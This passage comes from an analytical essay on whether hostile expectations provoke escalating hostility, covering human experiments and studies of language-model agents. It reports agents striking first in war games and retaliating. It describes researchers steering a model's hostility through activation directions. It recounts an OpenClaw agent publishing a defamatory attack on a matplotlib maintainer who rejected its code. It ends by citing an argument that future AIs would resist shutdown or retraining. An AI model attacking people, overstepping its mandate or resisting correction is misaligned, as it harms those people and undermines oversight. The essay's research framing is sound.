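The punishments became harsher from the early trials to the later ones. Each player's natural aggressiveness affected the later punishments that both players set, so a mild student paired with an aggressive one tended to punish more harshly than he otherwise would have. Most of this effect came through the early trials, when the aggressive student started harshly and his partner retaliated. By the later trials, both were setting higher levels. Players who had faced a harsh partner early on also reported wanting to hurt him and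 to gain something by it, such as getting him to stop.

This experiment comes close to showing the whole process, since one person's conduct changes another's and the exchange then grows. But Anderson and colleagues started from how aggressive the students already were, which can't be assigned at random, whereas Snyder and Swann planted a belief. An aggressive student may start with loud noise because he expects trouble or because he enjoys it, and his partner would respond to the noise either way. The experiment is good evidence that a harsh start makes a contest harsher, but it does little to show whether an expectation caused the harsh start.

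McCurry, May and Donaldson (2024), in *Both partners' negative emotion drives aggression during couples' conflict*, did not find the same growth between romantic partners, though they had expected to. In their experiment, 104 people, in couples, competed face to face for 30 rounds. The winner of each round chose how loud a blast the loser would hear through headphones, on a scale from 1 to 8. The two partners' average volumes were closely correlated, at 0.84 and at 0.90 in a follow-up with 58 people, but later rounds were no louder than earlier ones.

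The individual replies show how this can happen. People answered their partner's last blast with a louder one 46% of the time, a quieter one 39% of the time and one at the same level 15% of the time. In many couples, one partner usually raised the level and the other usually lowered it, as in the table where A overreacts and B holds back. On average, a reply was only 0.07 of a level louder than the blast before it.

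McCurry's result is weaker evidence against escalation than it looks. Only 23 of the 104 participants could reply at once. The rest had to wait 5, 10 or 15 seconds before choosing a volume, and McCurry and colleagues found that this calmed people down. Among winners who looked angry or disgusted, the average blast was 5.6 without a wait and 3.7 with one. So the test for escalation mostly used couples who had time to cool off. Many were also enjoying themselves, since they looked happy far more often than angry.

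Winners who could reply at once chose an average blast level of 3.4 when neither partner showed strong negative emotion, and 6.2 when both did. If each blast makes the other person angrier, and anger makes people return more than they got, then m and n could rise as the fight goes on. A couple might trade insults at a constant level for years until one bad evening raises the product of m and n above 1.

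The two noise studies disagree, and nobody has shown which of the several differences between them explains why. Anderson's students were strangers who couldn't see each other, while McCurry's couples could see each other's faces and had a relationship to protect. Takagi's face-to-face pairs suggest that being visible may matter even between strangers.

Hostility therefore grew over successive turns when strangers traded small pushes, when players took money from each other and when strangers punished each other from separate rooms. The original noise contest, the couples and the two players who copy each other show reciprocation without growth. In the cases where hostility grew, no researcher had started the exchange by planting a false belief that the other side was hostile. Experiments support both the step from a false expectation to hostile behavior and the step from hostile behavior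 to escalation, but it is still an inference that a false expectation leads to escalation. To test this, researchers would have to plant the belief and then track severity from turn to turn, which they could do with people or with a simulated town of language-model agents.

### What keeps real quarrels from growing

Laboratory experiments limit how far a hostile exchange can grow. For example, a player can't take more than $100 out of $100. A quarrel that reaches the limit stops growing but may stay there, so a limit protects people only if it is low. Limits can't explain every case of restraint. *Men's impulsivity underpins gender differences in aggressive behaviour* reports a noise contest with live opponents in which the loudest possible blast was 110 decibels, but the average choice was far below that.

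Outside the laboratory, people can increase the amount of harm they are able to do. *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior* points out that experiments usually hold this amount fixed, while many accounts of homicide describe an argument that turned deadly when someone fetched a weapon. The weaker person has the most reason to fetch one, since he can't win with his fists. This kind of growth comes in one jump, so a steady multiple describes it badly. Two men could insult each other at the same level all evening, with no sign in the exchange that one of them would fetch a knife.

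Expense also holds people back, and so does knowing that the other side will retaliate. One participant in McCurry's follow-up had lost several rounds in a row and was about to send a louder blast, but chose a lower one after realizing that the partner would probably do the same. Richardson's a and b represent the cost of arms but not this kind of foresight, which can restrain people before anyone has spent anything. It is less likely to restrain someone who thinks that the other side will attack whatever he does.

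People can also leave a quarrel, which the noise contests with live opponents didn't allow. The winner had to send a blast every time, so the gentlest choice was a quiet noise. Suppose a quarrel grows by 38% a turn, as in the finger experiment, but there is a 30% chance before each reply that someone walks away. Only about 6% of quarrels will last for eight replies. If abandoned quarrels count as zero, the average severity falls slightly with every turn, because 0.7 × 1.38 is about 0.97. But the few quarrels that last eight replies become about thirteen times as severe as they were at the start. Police officers mostly see those few, so they could easily conclude that quarrels usually escalate, when most end early without anyone calling the police.

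Neighbors, cellmates and countries that share a border can't leave so easily, so outside observers matter more to them. An observer feels neither side's push as his own, so he can compare the two on the same scale and tell both sides that they have been pressing harder. He can also make each side care about its reputation. But a crowd may encourage a fight, and even a fair-minded observer can misjudge one if he hasn't watched for long enough. For example, a parent who walks in just as the second child hits back will probably punish that child.

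## Whether language-model agents act on hostile expectations and provoke each other

Researchers can record every instruction that language-model agents receive and everything the agents do, so unlike a parent who walks in late on a fight, they can see how a conflict started. They can also give one agent a false belief, run the same encounter a hundred times, or change a single message and see what happens next. This makes such agents useful for studying provocation, although the results apply primarily to the agents and only by analogy to people.

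Researchers have tested parts of the process in a simulated town, in a game about starting wars, in prisoner's dilemmas and in an imaginary Stone Age. Some agents became more hostile when their instructions described others as a threat, and many struck first or kept retaliating. But these experiments either gave the same belief to both sides or planted no false belief, so they don't show whether one agent's mistaken expectation can bring out hostility in another.

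### A town where both sides feel threatened

In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) ran a virtual town of 25 language-model agents for three simulated days. Each agent had a job and a personality, kept a memory of what it had seen and said, planned its own day and talked to the agents it met. The researchers randomly assigned the agents to Group A or Group B, names that had no other meaning.

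They then repeatedly added statements to what each agent perceived and remembered. In some runs, the statements described the agent as feeling that the other group threatened its safety and resources, which psychologists call a realistic threat. In others, the threat was symbolic, a threat to the group's values and traditions. Some runs combined the two and some had neither, with ten runs of each kind. A separate language model judged which logged actions were hostile to the other group. One agent arrived late at a discussion, shouted, and set out a plan to dismantle Group B.

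Agents with the realistic threat in their input committed more hostile acts. In a statistical model that predicts the logarithm of the hourly rate, the coefficient was 0.33 for realistic threat and 0.16 for symbolic threat. If the researchers coded each threat as absent or present, these coefficients mean about 39% and 17% more hostile acts per hour. Symbolic threat added almost nothing when the realistic threat was also present.

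Agents committed fewer hostile acts after an hour with more peaceful contact between the groups (a coefficient of −0.46). The researchers did not arrange this contact, so its effect is less certain than that of the threats. They controlled for differences between agents and for how hostile an agent had just been, but could not control for everything else that makes an hour peaceful, such as who happened to be in the café. In further runs, housing the groups in separate parts of town reduced hostile acts overall, though not among members of a group that outnumbered the other 20 to 5.

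The town is a poor test of behavioral confirmation because agents on both sides received the statements. Suppose an agent in Group A insults an agent in Group B, and the Group B agent insults it back. The Group B agent may be responding to the insult, or it may be acting on its own instruction to feel threatened. To tell these apart, the researchers would have had to give the statements to Group A alone.

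Hostility peaked early and then fluctuated downward, even though the researchers kept renewing the statements. If the agents had mainly been provoking each other, we would expect it to have grown as the insults accumulated. Hostility in one hour predicted only slightly more hostility in the next (0.04). The threats also made hateful language much more common, but that language did not predict more hateful language or more hostile acts an hour later. Agents' bias toward their own group lasted longer. The researchers measured this bias by questioning a temporary copy of each agent, so that the questions could not influence the original. The agents may still have had short quarrels, because an hourly analysis can miss one that starts and ends within minutes.

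Two features of the design make the effect of the threats hard to interpret. First, a statement such as "You strongly feel physically threatened by Group B" tells the agent what to feel, whereas the perceivers in the noise contest read a description of their opponent. A language model may treat the statement as an instruction to act threatened. Second, the agents in the no-threat runs were told that they did *not* feel threatened. So the town, like the noise contest, has no neutral group, and part of the 39% could come from this reassurance calming the agents in the no-threat runs.

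Abdurahman and colleagues used Mistral Small because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 had suppressed hostility or refused to produce it in preliminary tests. Training can evidently keep a model from acting on a threat like this, at least when the hostility would consist of insults and intimidation.

### Threat and hostility inside the model

A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and updates them layer by layer before producing each word. To find patterns in these numbers that correspond to threat, Abdurahman and colleagues averaged the activations for 120 short scenes in which another group threatened someone's safety or resources, then subtracted the average for 120 matched scenes without a threat. The difference is a direction, and a new text's score is how far its activations lie along it. On 300 new scenes of each kind, the threatening scenes scored about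 2.9 standard deviations higher than the harmless ones. A separate direction for symbolic threat gave a smaller gap of 1.25 standard deviations. The statements used in the town also scored high on the expected directions.

To find a direction for hostility, the researchers told the model to respond to encounters with the other group, sometimes with hostility and sometimes without, and compared the activations. They then added this direction to the model's activations while it responded to 20 new encounters, without any instruction to be hostile. GPT-4o rated the hostility of the replies from 1 to 5. The average rose from 1.63 to 4.44 when they added the direction and fell to 1.40 when they subtracted it.

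Adding the direction produced more hostile replies, which shows that the researchers had found a way to control hostility. This is weak evidence about expectations, though, because they built the direction from hostile replies, so the increase is not surprising.

A better test of the link from belief to action added the activation pattern that the threat statements produce. This also made the replies more hostile, but only modestly, by 0.55 standard deviations for the realistic threat and 0.78 for the symbolic one. The researchers think the effect may be small because the added pattern carries over details of the original statements and obscures the current scene. In the town, by contrast, the realistic threat had the larger effect. The activation experiments therefore support the claim that threatening statements make this model more hostile, but they don't explain why some threats led to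 more hostile acts than others.

### Striking first

Models that won't write insults may still attack in an abstract game. In the game used in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), each agent either attacks or does nothing, and the first attack ends the game. The prompt ranked the outcomes from best to worst, without giving numbers: attacking an agent that did nothing, peace, attacking each other, and doing nothing while under attack. Copies of the same model played against each other, without knowing that a game would stop after ten rounds. Chupilkin also tried versions with three agents, with public messages, and with the number of rounds stated in advance. The table shows how many of the 20 games in each combination ended in war, meaning at least one agent attacked.

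| Games that ended in war | Two agents | Three agents | Two agents with messages | Two agents, known end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Google's Gemini | 90% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 30% | 100% |
| Anthropic's Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 42.5% | 100% |

In the basic two-agent game, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first round, before either agent had seen the other do anything. The attackers were therefore acting on their initial expectations or goals rather than responding to provocation.

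The mix of one-sided and mutual attacks looks as if each copy had made its own choice at a fixed rate. If each copy of GPT-5 Mini independently attacks half of the time, both hold back in a quarter of games, which gives the war rate of 75%. The same calculation for all four models predicts about 26 one-sided attacks and 26 mutual ones, and the actual numbers were 25 and 27.

Adding a third agent raises the chance of war even if no agent becomes more aggressive, because there is one more that might attack. If each agent had attacked at the same rate as before, the share of games ending in war would have risen from 65% to about 71%. The actual share was about ten points higher, which suggests that agents also became more willing to attack. Most of that further increase comes from Sonnet. Two copies of Sonnet never fought in the basic game, but 6 of its 20 games with three copies ended in war.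 Chupilkin found that agents in the larger games wrote more about their vulnerability, since each had two others to trust.

Wars fell when agents could send messages, and the whole drop came in the first round, from 51 wars to 33. Chupilkin attributes the drop to signaling and reciprocity, but agents could read each other's messages only from the second round on. The difference must come from the prompt, which told agents that they could send public messages. This may have led them to expect cooperation, or just made the game sound friendlier. Some agents did use the messages inventively. For example, one copy of GPT-5 proposed that whoever wanted to attack should announce it a round ahead, so that neither had to fear a surprise.

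Stating the number of rounds had the largest effect. Even Sonnet went from no wars to 20 in 20 games, although its opponent hadn't changed. In the last round, an agent has no future peace to lose by attacking, so a self-interested agent attacks. If both agents know this, they have no reason to hold back in the ninth round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Agents often wrote out these steps in their reasoning, and in 60 of the 80 games war began immediately.

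Chupilkin asked every agent to write down its reasons in each round and sorted the entries by recurring phrases. In the basic game, 27.9% of entries were about precaution or pre-emption, and 50.8% were about trying to cooperate in a game with no known end. With three agents, the share about precaution or pre-emption was higher, at 34.4%, and the share about cooperation was lower, at 41.1%. Letting agents send messages raised the share about trust and signaling from 5.1% to 14.0%.

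These percentages mostly reflect agents that kept the peace, because they played more rounds and so wrote more entries. Two agents that go to war in the first round write two entries in total, while two that keep the peace for ten rounds write twenty. The 80 basic games would have produced about 666 entries, only about 106 of them from games that ended in war. About 186 entries (27.9%) were precautionary, so at least 80 of those must come from games in which nobody attacked. Agents often wrote about the danger of an attack and still held back. Chupilkin warns that these entries are generated text and don't reveal hidden mental states with certainty.

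The game also cannot show a hostile expectation confirming itself, because the first attack ends the game. The agent under attack never responds, so the attacker cannot misread its response. The payoffs give agents both fear and greed as reasons to attack, as in a prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5 gave both reasons in a single sentence, writing that attacking brings its best outcome if the others do nothing and avoids its worst if any of them would attack. If the payoffs ranked peace above a successful attack, as in the stag hunt, fear would be the main reason to strike first.

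### After one hostile act

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment on retaliation by language models, reported in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4 play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a simple program. The program defected in the first round and cooperated from then on, but GPT-4 never cooperated again. The result stayed the same when they changed the names and order of the options, or described the payoffs as dollars or coins instead of points.

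Self-interest explains GPT-4's defections at least as well as suspicion that the other player would defect again. In another version of the game, the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 still defected in every round, which earned it the most points.

GPT-4 became more forgiving when the prompt mentioned that the other player can sometimes make mistakes, and it started cooperating again in the third round. The other player's defection was the same as before, and the prompt had changed only what it might mean. In Dodge's experiment, boys likewise held back when another boy had clearly not meant to spoil their puzzle. However, GPT-4 may have taken the remark about mistakes as a hint to forgive. The researchers had set it to give its most likely answer every time, so repeating a game would have shown little about how much its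 behavior varies.

Newer models differ in how they respond to a defection. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma between language models and well-known programmed strategies. The more successful strategies received more copies in the next phase. Google's Gemini models retaliated against defectors and exploited cooperative opponents. OpenAI's models stayed cooperative even among hostile opponents, and did badly there as a result. Anthropic's Claude was the quickest to restore cooperation after either side defected. These were small models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the differences may not hold for the companies' later models.

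The models had to explain every move, and Payne and Alloui-Cros quote one explanation as an illustration that resembles Kelly's story of the man who throws rocks. In the fourth round of a match, Gemini wrote that its opponent had defected twice and cooperated once. Gemini decided to defect, partly because the opponent seemed likely to defect too. The opponent was a program called generous tit for tat, which plays tit for tat but forgives one defection in ten. It defects only if the other player has just defected, so its two defections must have been responses to Gemini's defections in the first two rounds. Gemini's explanation doesn't mention its own defections.

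The program always cooperates with a player who cooperates, so we know it would have cooperated if Gemini had, whereas we could only guess what a human opponent would have done. Gemini also chose badly by its own standard of maximizing points. The match had a one in four chance of ending after each round, so steady cooperation would have earned it 12 points on average, compared with about 9 for steady defection.

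This match contains most of the process, since Gemini's acts changed its opponent's behavior and Gemini then treated that behavior as evidence about the opponent. But there is no evidence that a hostile expectation started it. Gemini may have defected in the first round simply because defecting against a cooperator scores 5 points. The match is also a single example out of thousands of decisions, so it doesn't show how often models make this mistake.

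### Rivals in a simulated Stone Age

An agent can also keep expecting hostility from a victim that does nothing to confirm the expectation. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulated a small society of hunter-gatherers in which GPT-5 mini controlled every agent. Agents could hunt, gather, share food, have children, rob and fight. The researchers gave each agent one of four moral types: selfish, caring only for family, helping those who helped in return, or helping everyone. In most runs, agents could see each other's types.

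In one run with scarce food, an agent of the type that rewards helpfulness sent a message in the first step calling the two selfish agents threats and proposing that the others build up their strength and then kill them. Neither selfish agent had done anything yet. In the next step, one of them, agent 7, attacked the other, agent 8, and reduced its health from 20 points to 14. Agent 7 said it attacked because an agent of its own type would compete with it to reproduce and was therefore the most dangerous. Its instructions stressed survival and reproduction but did not tell it to attack other selfish agents.

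Agent 7 kept attacking. Agent 8 never fought back and spent its turns trying to arrange hunts with the others, who ignored it. They killed agent 8 in step 10 and agent 7 in step 15.

Judging by its stated reason, agent 7 acted on its expectation of hostility. But agent 8 did not become hostile in response, so there was no behavioral confirmation. Agent 8's restraint did not protect it, because agent 7 suspected it because of its type, which agent 8 could not change. Agent 8 would have done no worse by playing tit for tat.

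The other agents' suspicion also came from a label, which was true because the researchers had made both agents selfish. Jussim would call this an accurate expectation. Yet agent 8 attacks nobody in Zhou and colleagues' account, so an expectation that is right about a category can still be wrong about what a particular member will do.

Hiding the types delayed the decline of the selfish agents by about 30 steps. At first the other agents took them for cooperators, and they had children. Then the others noticed that the family never shared and excluded it from hunts. This suggests that the visible label made the others act sooner. But these runs also had twice as much food as the run with agents 7 and 8, so the label was not the only difference.

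Zhou and colleagues describe killings like this as rare, and they ran only four simulations with scarce food. They still argue that selfish agents fail partly because they destroy one another. Agent 7's case shows how that could happen. But selfish agents survived to the end in one of the four runs, while the family-minded agents, which had no such quarrel among themselves, survived in none.

### The same game in different words

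Agents' behavior can depend heavily on wording that has nothing to do with the other side. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and changed only how the prompt presented the character assigned to each agent. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when the presentation was plain, but 23.0% of the time when the same character was presented more descriptively.

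The largest difference between formats was about as big for Claude Haiku 4.5 (77.7 percentage points), but smaller for Gemini 2.5 Flash (36.0) and DeepSeek V3.2 (7.7). Ye and colleagues also described the game in terms of morality or risk, which changed cooperation by at most 19.3 points. Renaming a game seems to change how people play by changing what they expect of each other. A persona's format contains no information about the other player, yet it affected most of these models more than the description of the game did.

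Sensitivity to prompt wording is a serious problem for experiments on hostile expectations. Suppose a researcher adds the sentence "Your partner is known to be aggressive" and cooperation falls by 20 points. The model may have responded to the warning, or only to the prompt being longer and more dramatic. Comparing two prompts doesn't separate these explanations if the prompts differ in more than meaning. The first-round effect of messages in Chupilkin's game may reflect such differences. A researcher can still test ten reasonable prompts, even though, as Chupilkin argues, no study could test every possible one because nobody can say which prompts to count.

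Some results are more reliable. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote their prompts, another model could still identify the agents' moral types from their behavior almost as accurately as before. This shows that the agents kept playing their assigned roles, but it doesn't show that the killings would have happened again.

Ye and colleagues also compared how much the persona's format mattered against different opponents. Switching from the plain to the descriptive persona changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27.1 points on average when it played four fixed programs, and by 75.2 points when it played a copy of itself. Claude Haiku and Gemini showed a similar increase, but for DeepSeek the effect was smaller when two copies played each other.

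Mutual provocation could produce this pattern. If the new wording makes one agent defect slightly more often, the other may defect in response, and the small initial difference grows. But both copies received the new wording, so each may have become less cooperative on its own. One of the fixed programs also defected in every round, so the persona probably made little difference against it, which lowered the average. Changing only one copy's persona and observing the other would show how much of the increase comes from provocation.

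### A test of the whole process

An experiment could test the whole process in the same way, by changing one agent and measuring the other. Suppose the perceiver, A, and the target, B, each run a company and share a warehouse. In each of twelve rounds, they exchange messages and choose a move, ranging from sharing space fairly to blocking the other's deliveries. They can also leave and rent space elsewhere. Both earn the most by sharing fairly, so neither has a financial reason to attack.

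Before the first round, the researcher adds a false note to A's input saying that B cheated its last two partners. The note should describe B's conduct, not A's feelings. B receives the same instructions in every run and can't see the note. At the end, raters judge only B's messages and moves, without knowing which run they are looking at. They don't see A's side because A may report that B was hostile whatever B did. The table gives invented results for four kinds of run.

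| A's note | What B receives | B's average hostility (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | A's own messages and moves | 1.0 |
| False and hostile, about B | A's own messages and moves | 1.8 |
| False and hostile, about B | Neutral messages and moves | 1.0 |
| Hostile, about another company | A's own messages and moves | 1.1 |

With these results, the note about B raises B's hostility by 0.8. In the neutral runs, another program replaces A's messages and moves before they reach B. The increase disappears, so the note must have affected B through A's messages and moves. If B's hostility had stayed at 1.8, the note would have been reaching B some other way, perhaps through a memory file that both agents can read. Replacing only A's messages and keeping its moves would show which of the two made B more hostile.

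Reading about cheating might make A unpleasant to everyone, including agents it has no reason to distrust. The run with a note about another company checks for this problem, which also affected Chen and Bargh's priming experiment. In the invented results, this general unpleasantness accounts for only 0.1 of the increase, and the rest depends on what A reads about B.

Testing for perceptual confirmation requires a separate run in which B's replies come from a script. If A describes the scripted B as more hostile after reading the note, the difference comes entirely from A's interpretation, as it did for the students who watched the girl on tape. The researcher could then compare the size of this bias with the change in B's behavior when B is free to respond.

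To test for escalation, the researcher has to track the severity of each move from round to round. If the severity of B's moves settles at 1.8, the note has produced hostility but not escalation. This test also needs runs without the note, because a competition might escalate without any false belief.

Researchers can run a further check on software agents that is impossible with people. They can save the exchange after round four, then continue it fifty times with A's hostile message and fifty times with a neutral one. Any consistent difference in B's next move comes from that message, because everything before it is identical. They could also pair B with a newcomer, once with B's record of A and once without it. If B is hostile to the newcomer only when it has the record, deleting or correcting the record may be enough to stop the hostility.

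The results would have to hold across several wordings of the note, several persona formats and different models for A and B. Two copies of Sonnet might never fight, and two copies of GPT-5 might fight without any note, so testing either pair alone could mislead. If the note's effect reversed when the persona was written as a list instead of a paragraph, the effect would depend on formatting, and the experiment would show very little about hostile expectations.

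Even a clear result would not show how often agents form such beliefs on their own. To test that, a researcher would give A no note and expose it to ambiguous events, such as a late delivery or two days without an answer. The researcher would then check what A writes in its record, whether it asks B for an explanation, and whether its summary keeps the suspicion but drops the facts. An agent that usually asks before it accuses would seldom start the process, even if it behaves badly once someone has planted the belief.

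## Hostile expectations between people and AI agents

People also come to an AI agent with suspicions from films, news stories or the last thing they read about the product. Researchers have changed what people believe about an AI without changing the AI. They know less about agents that treat a person as an enemy. The best-documented case is a quarrel over a small change to a free program.

### What users believe about a chatbot

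In *Influencing Human-AI Interaction by Priming Beliefs About AI*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked 310 people to try a chatbot that offered mental health support. They told some people that the chatbot cared about its users, some that it wanted to manipulate them, and the rest that it had no motives. The chatbot was either GPT-3, an early large language model, or a version of ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s.

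People who thought the chatbot was caring rated it more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. They also wrote more positively and got more positive replies, while the opposite happened with users who expected a manipulative chatbot. This gap widened as the conversations went on. The descriptions had stronger effects with GPT-3 than with ELIZA.

This looks like a mild form of behavioral confirmation. GPT-3 was built to continue text, so a cold message made a cold reply more likely. But a gloomy conversation about someone's mental health isn't hostile, and the chatbot had nothing to gain or lose.

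Only 44% of users who were told that the chatbot was manipulative came to believe it, while 88% believed the caring description and 79% the neutral one. Comparing users by what the researchers told them therefore probably understates the effect of a firm suspicion. Comparing them by what they ended up believing could also mislead, because some may have decided that the chatbot was manipulative after the conversation went badly.

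Developers have since trained chatbots to stay friendly with rude users, so a current one would probably be harder to provoke into hostility. A suspicious user might still distrust it, because a manipulative chatbot would also be polite, and he can take every kind reply as part of the manipulation. Perceptual confirmation could therefore continue after training has removed most behavioral confirmation.

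### Betraying a program to see what it does

In *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people aged 18 to 29 played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and earned money according to their scores. Each played 50 rounds against a supposed human, 50 against a supposed rule-based AI and 50 against a language model, in random order. All three opponents were actually GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to maximize its own score.

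| Rounds in which participants cooperated | Supposed human | Supposed rule-based AI | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 54.0% | 47.5% | 47.7% |
| Men | 58.4% | 42.4% | 51.1% |
| Women | about 49.6% | 52.7% | about 44.3% |

The two approximate figures for women follow from the other numbers, since there were 15 men and 15 women. For women facing the language model, Jiang and colleagues report 42.4%, with the same spread as for men facing the rule-based AI. That figure doesn't fit their overall average and is probably a copying error.

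In interviews afterwards, participants said they had betrayed the rule-based AI earlier to find out how it would punish them, but were more careful with the language model. One worried that it would label them as someone who tends to betray, and that cooperation would then be hard to restore.

Participants' behavior only partly matched what they said in the interviews. Over all 50 rounds, they cooperated with the two supposed AIs at practically the same rate. Jiang and colleagues report less cooperation with the rule-based AI in the early rounds, when probing should show up, but they base this on curves fitted to the data and did not test the early gap separately. Men did cooperate less with the rule-based AI than with the language model, but women cooperated more with it. Participants' views of rule-based programs therefore do not easily explain how the women, half of the sample, behaved.

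The evidence for a difference between the human and the two AIs is also weak. The difference is about 6.5 percentage points, and it would no longer be statistically significant after a standard correction for three comparisons.

Betraying an opponent can be a reasonable way to learn how it punishes betrayal, but it is a poor way to learn whether it would have cooperated, just as throwing rocks at a neighbor's dog is a poor way to learn whether the dog is hostile. The betrayal can also end cooperation for the rest of the game. In Akata and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 always defected after its opponent had defected once.

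Early betrayal doesn't show that people expected hostility, either. One participant dismissed the rule-based AI because it "cannot actually obtain money", which sounds more like a lack of guilt than fear. Similarly, participants in *Algorithm Exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) expected AI agents to be as cooperative as people but cooperated with them less. In *Human Cooperation with Artificial Agents Varies Across Countries* (2025), Karpus and colleagues found this exploitation in the United States but not in Japan, so it isn't a fixed human response to machines.

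The labels had a clearer effect on how people judged betrayal. When asked which of the two supposed AIs they condemned more for betraying them, 25 of the 30 participants chose the language model. One participant felt nothing when the rule-based AI defected, because they thought it was only following its code. Another was very angry that the language model had defected in the last round. The same model had made both moves, so the anger depended on how much intention people saw behind them. This is close to hostile attribution, although a player who defects in the last round is taking advantage of the other player.

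One result in the study hints that the labels also changed the opponent's behavior. Jiang and colleagues counted how often, after mutual cooperation had broken down, the opponent made a cooperative move that the participant didn't match. The rate was about 0.44 when the opponent was labeled human and 0.36 when it was labeled a language model. GPT-4 Turbo had the same instructions each time, so it may have become more conciliatory because people treated a supposed human better. But the count also depends on how quickly people accepted such offers, and the researchers use it as a measure of forgiveness. Settling the question would require comparing the model's own moves under each label, round by round.

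### An agent attacks a maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its code. The volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* and his later posts. He helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. Coding agents had been flooding the project with poor contributions, so the maintainers required a human who understood the code to take responsibility for every change.

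The agent called itself MJ Rathbun. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model work on a computer and use online accounts with little supervision. It submitted a change that it said would speed up one operation by 36%. Shambaugh closed the request. In *WTF*, Mossdorf quotes him explaining that the agent's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and that the task was "intended for human contributors".

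Shambaugh had reserved this task to help new programmers learn how the project works. He had spent longer writing it up than it would have taken him to make the change himself. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and dependent on the machine, so they wouldn't have accepted the code from anyone.

The agent searched his record and published an article on its blog accusing him of gatekeeping. It complained that the project had accepted a 25% improvement from him but refused its own 36% improvement. It also claimed that he was insecure, felt threatened by an AI doing this work, and was protecting his "little fiefdom". Willison (2026) reports, in a post also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that the agent then linked to the article in the project's discussion thread and told Shambaugh that his prejudice was hurting matplotlib.

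The agent was right that Shambaugh had refused the code because it came from an AI, but it had no evidence for the motives it attributed to him. The boys in Dodge's experiment had to guess why someone had spoiled their puzzle, whereas this agent already had an explanation and substituted a more hostile one. Shambaugh was applying a rule about a category of contributor, which the project had adopted because of bad code, and he had not expected hostility from the agent.

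Most people in the thread sided with him. Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)*, a timeline from before the operator came forward, reports 245 thumbs down and 7 thumbs up for the agent's comment. Another maintainer, Tim Hoffmann, explained that volunteers have little time for reviewing and that whoever runs an agent should check its code first. The agent's second post listed "fight back" among its lessons. After more criticism, the agent published a third post, admitting it had crossed a line and promising to read projects' guidelines more carefully. The maintainers eventually locked the thread.

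The attack got more support elsewhere. Shambaugh estimates that a quarter of the comments he saw across the internet sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its article instead of to his account of events or the thread. This is his impression of comments about himself, but it makes sense that people who had read only the accusation were more likely to believe it.

According to Longterm Wiki, other projects also put warnings on the agent's contributions, and a maintainer of one suggested blocking it. If they did this because of the attack, the agent helped bring about the exclusion it complained of. But they may have done it only because they noticed that it was an OpenClaw agent. The timeline isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, so the case is weak evidence of behavioral confirmation.

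### A hostile reading or a scripted character

The agent's operator came forward anonymously later that month. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software on its own. He said he had neither asked for the attack nor read it before the agent published it. His messages were usually short, such as a question about what code the agent had fixed or an instruction to respond however it wanted. When the agent reported the criticism, he told it to act more professionally. He left it running for six days after the attack.

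He also published SOUL.md, the file that described the agent's character. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down when it was right, and "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you". It contained no instruction to attack anyone, and even included one not to be an asshole.

The line about bullies is a hostile expectation because it suggests that people the agent meets may try to push it around. The threat statements in Abdurahman and colleagues' simulated town were similar, but they named a particular group. A commenter on Hacker News argues that lines like these led the agent to misinterpret what had happened to its code. If the commenter is right, the agent was playing a scripted character, and the script encouraged it to see hostility in what had happened.

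The attack could also have come from the character alone. Angry posts about gatekeeping are common in open-source software, and a model playing a proud, combative programmer might write one after any refusal, however it interpreted the reason. To separate the two explanations, someone could give the same model the same refusal many times, with and without the line about bullies, and have it describe the maintainer's motives before choosing what to do. The hostile reading would matter if removing the line changed how the model described his motives and then what it did. If the model attacked equally often whatever motives it described, the character would be enough to explain the attack.

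Nobody can run that test on the original agent with much confidence. The operator switched between models from several companies, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) lists the model as unknown. He also doesn't know when the line "Don't stand down" was added to the file. The agent could edit the file, and in remarks quoted on Hacker News the operator guesses that some of the wording changed after he connected the agent to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. So the agent may have written part of the script.

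The operator may also have ordered the attack and denied it. Shambaugh found that the agent had been active day and night for 59 hours and published the article 8 hours into that stretch. This makes it unlikely that a person was typing everything, but one instruction would have been enough. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might do this on its own, but noted that it would be trivial to prompt one to do it. Shambaugh believes the operator's account. The combative script is well documented, and the article contains the hostile reading. It's plausible that the script caused that reading, but this is untested.

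### Reasons to strike first

An agent with a blog can embarrass someone, but it has no reason to think it could win a serious fight. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein consider AI systems that could win one. They assume that some future systems will be about as capable as people, make long-term plans, and pursue goals that people don't share. People will want to switch such a system off or retrain it, and either would stop it from achieving its goals. The law also gives it no way to own anything or enforce a promise.

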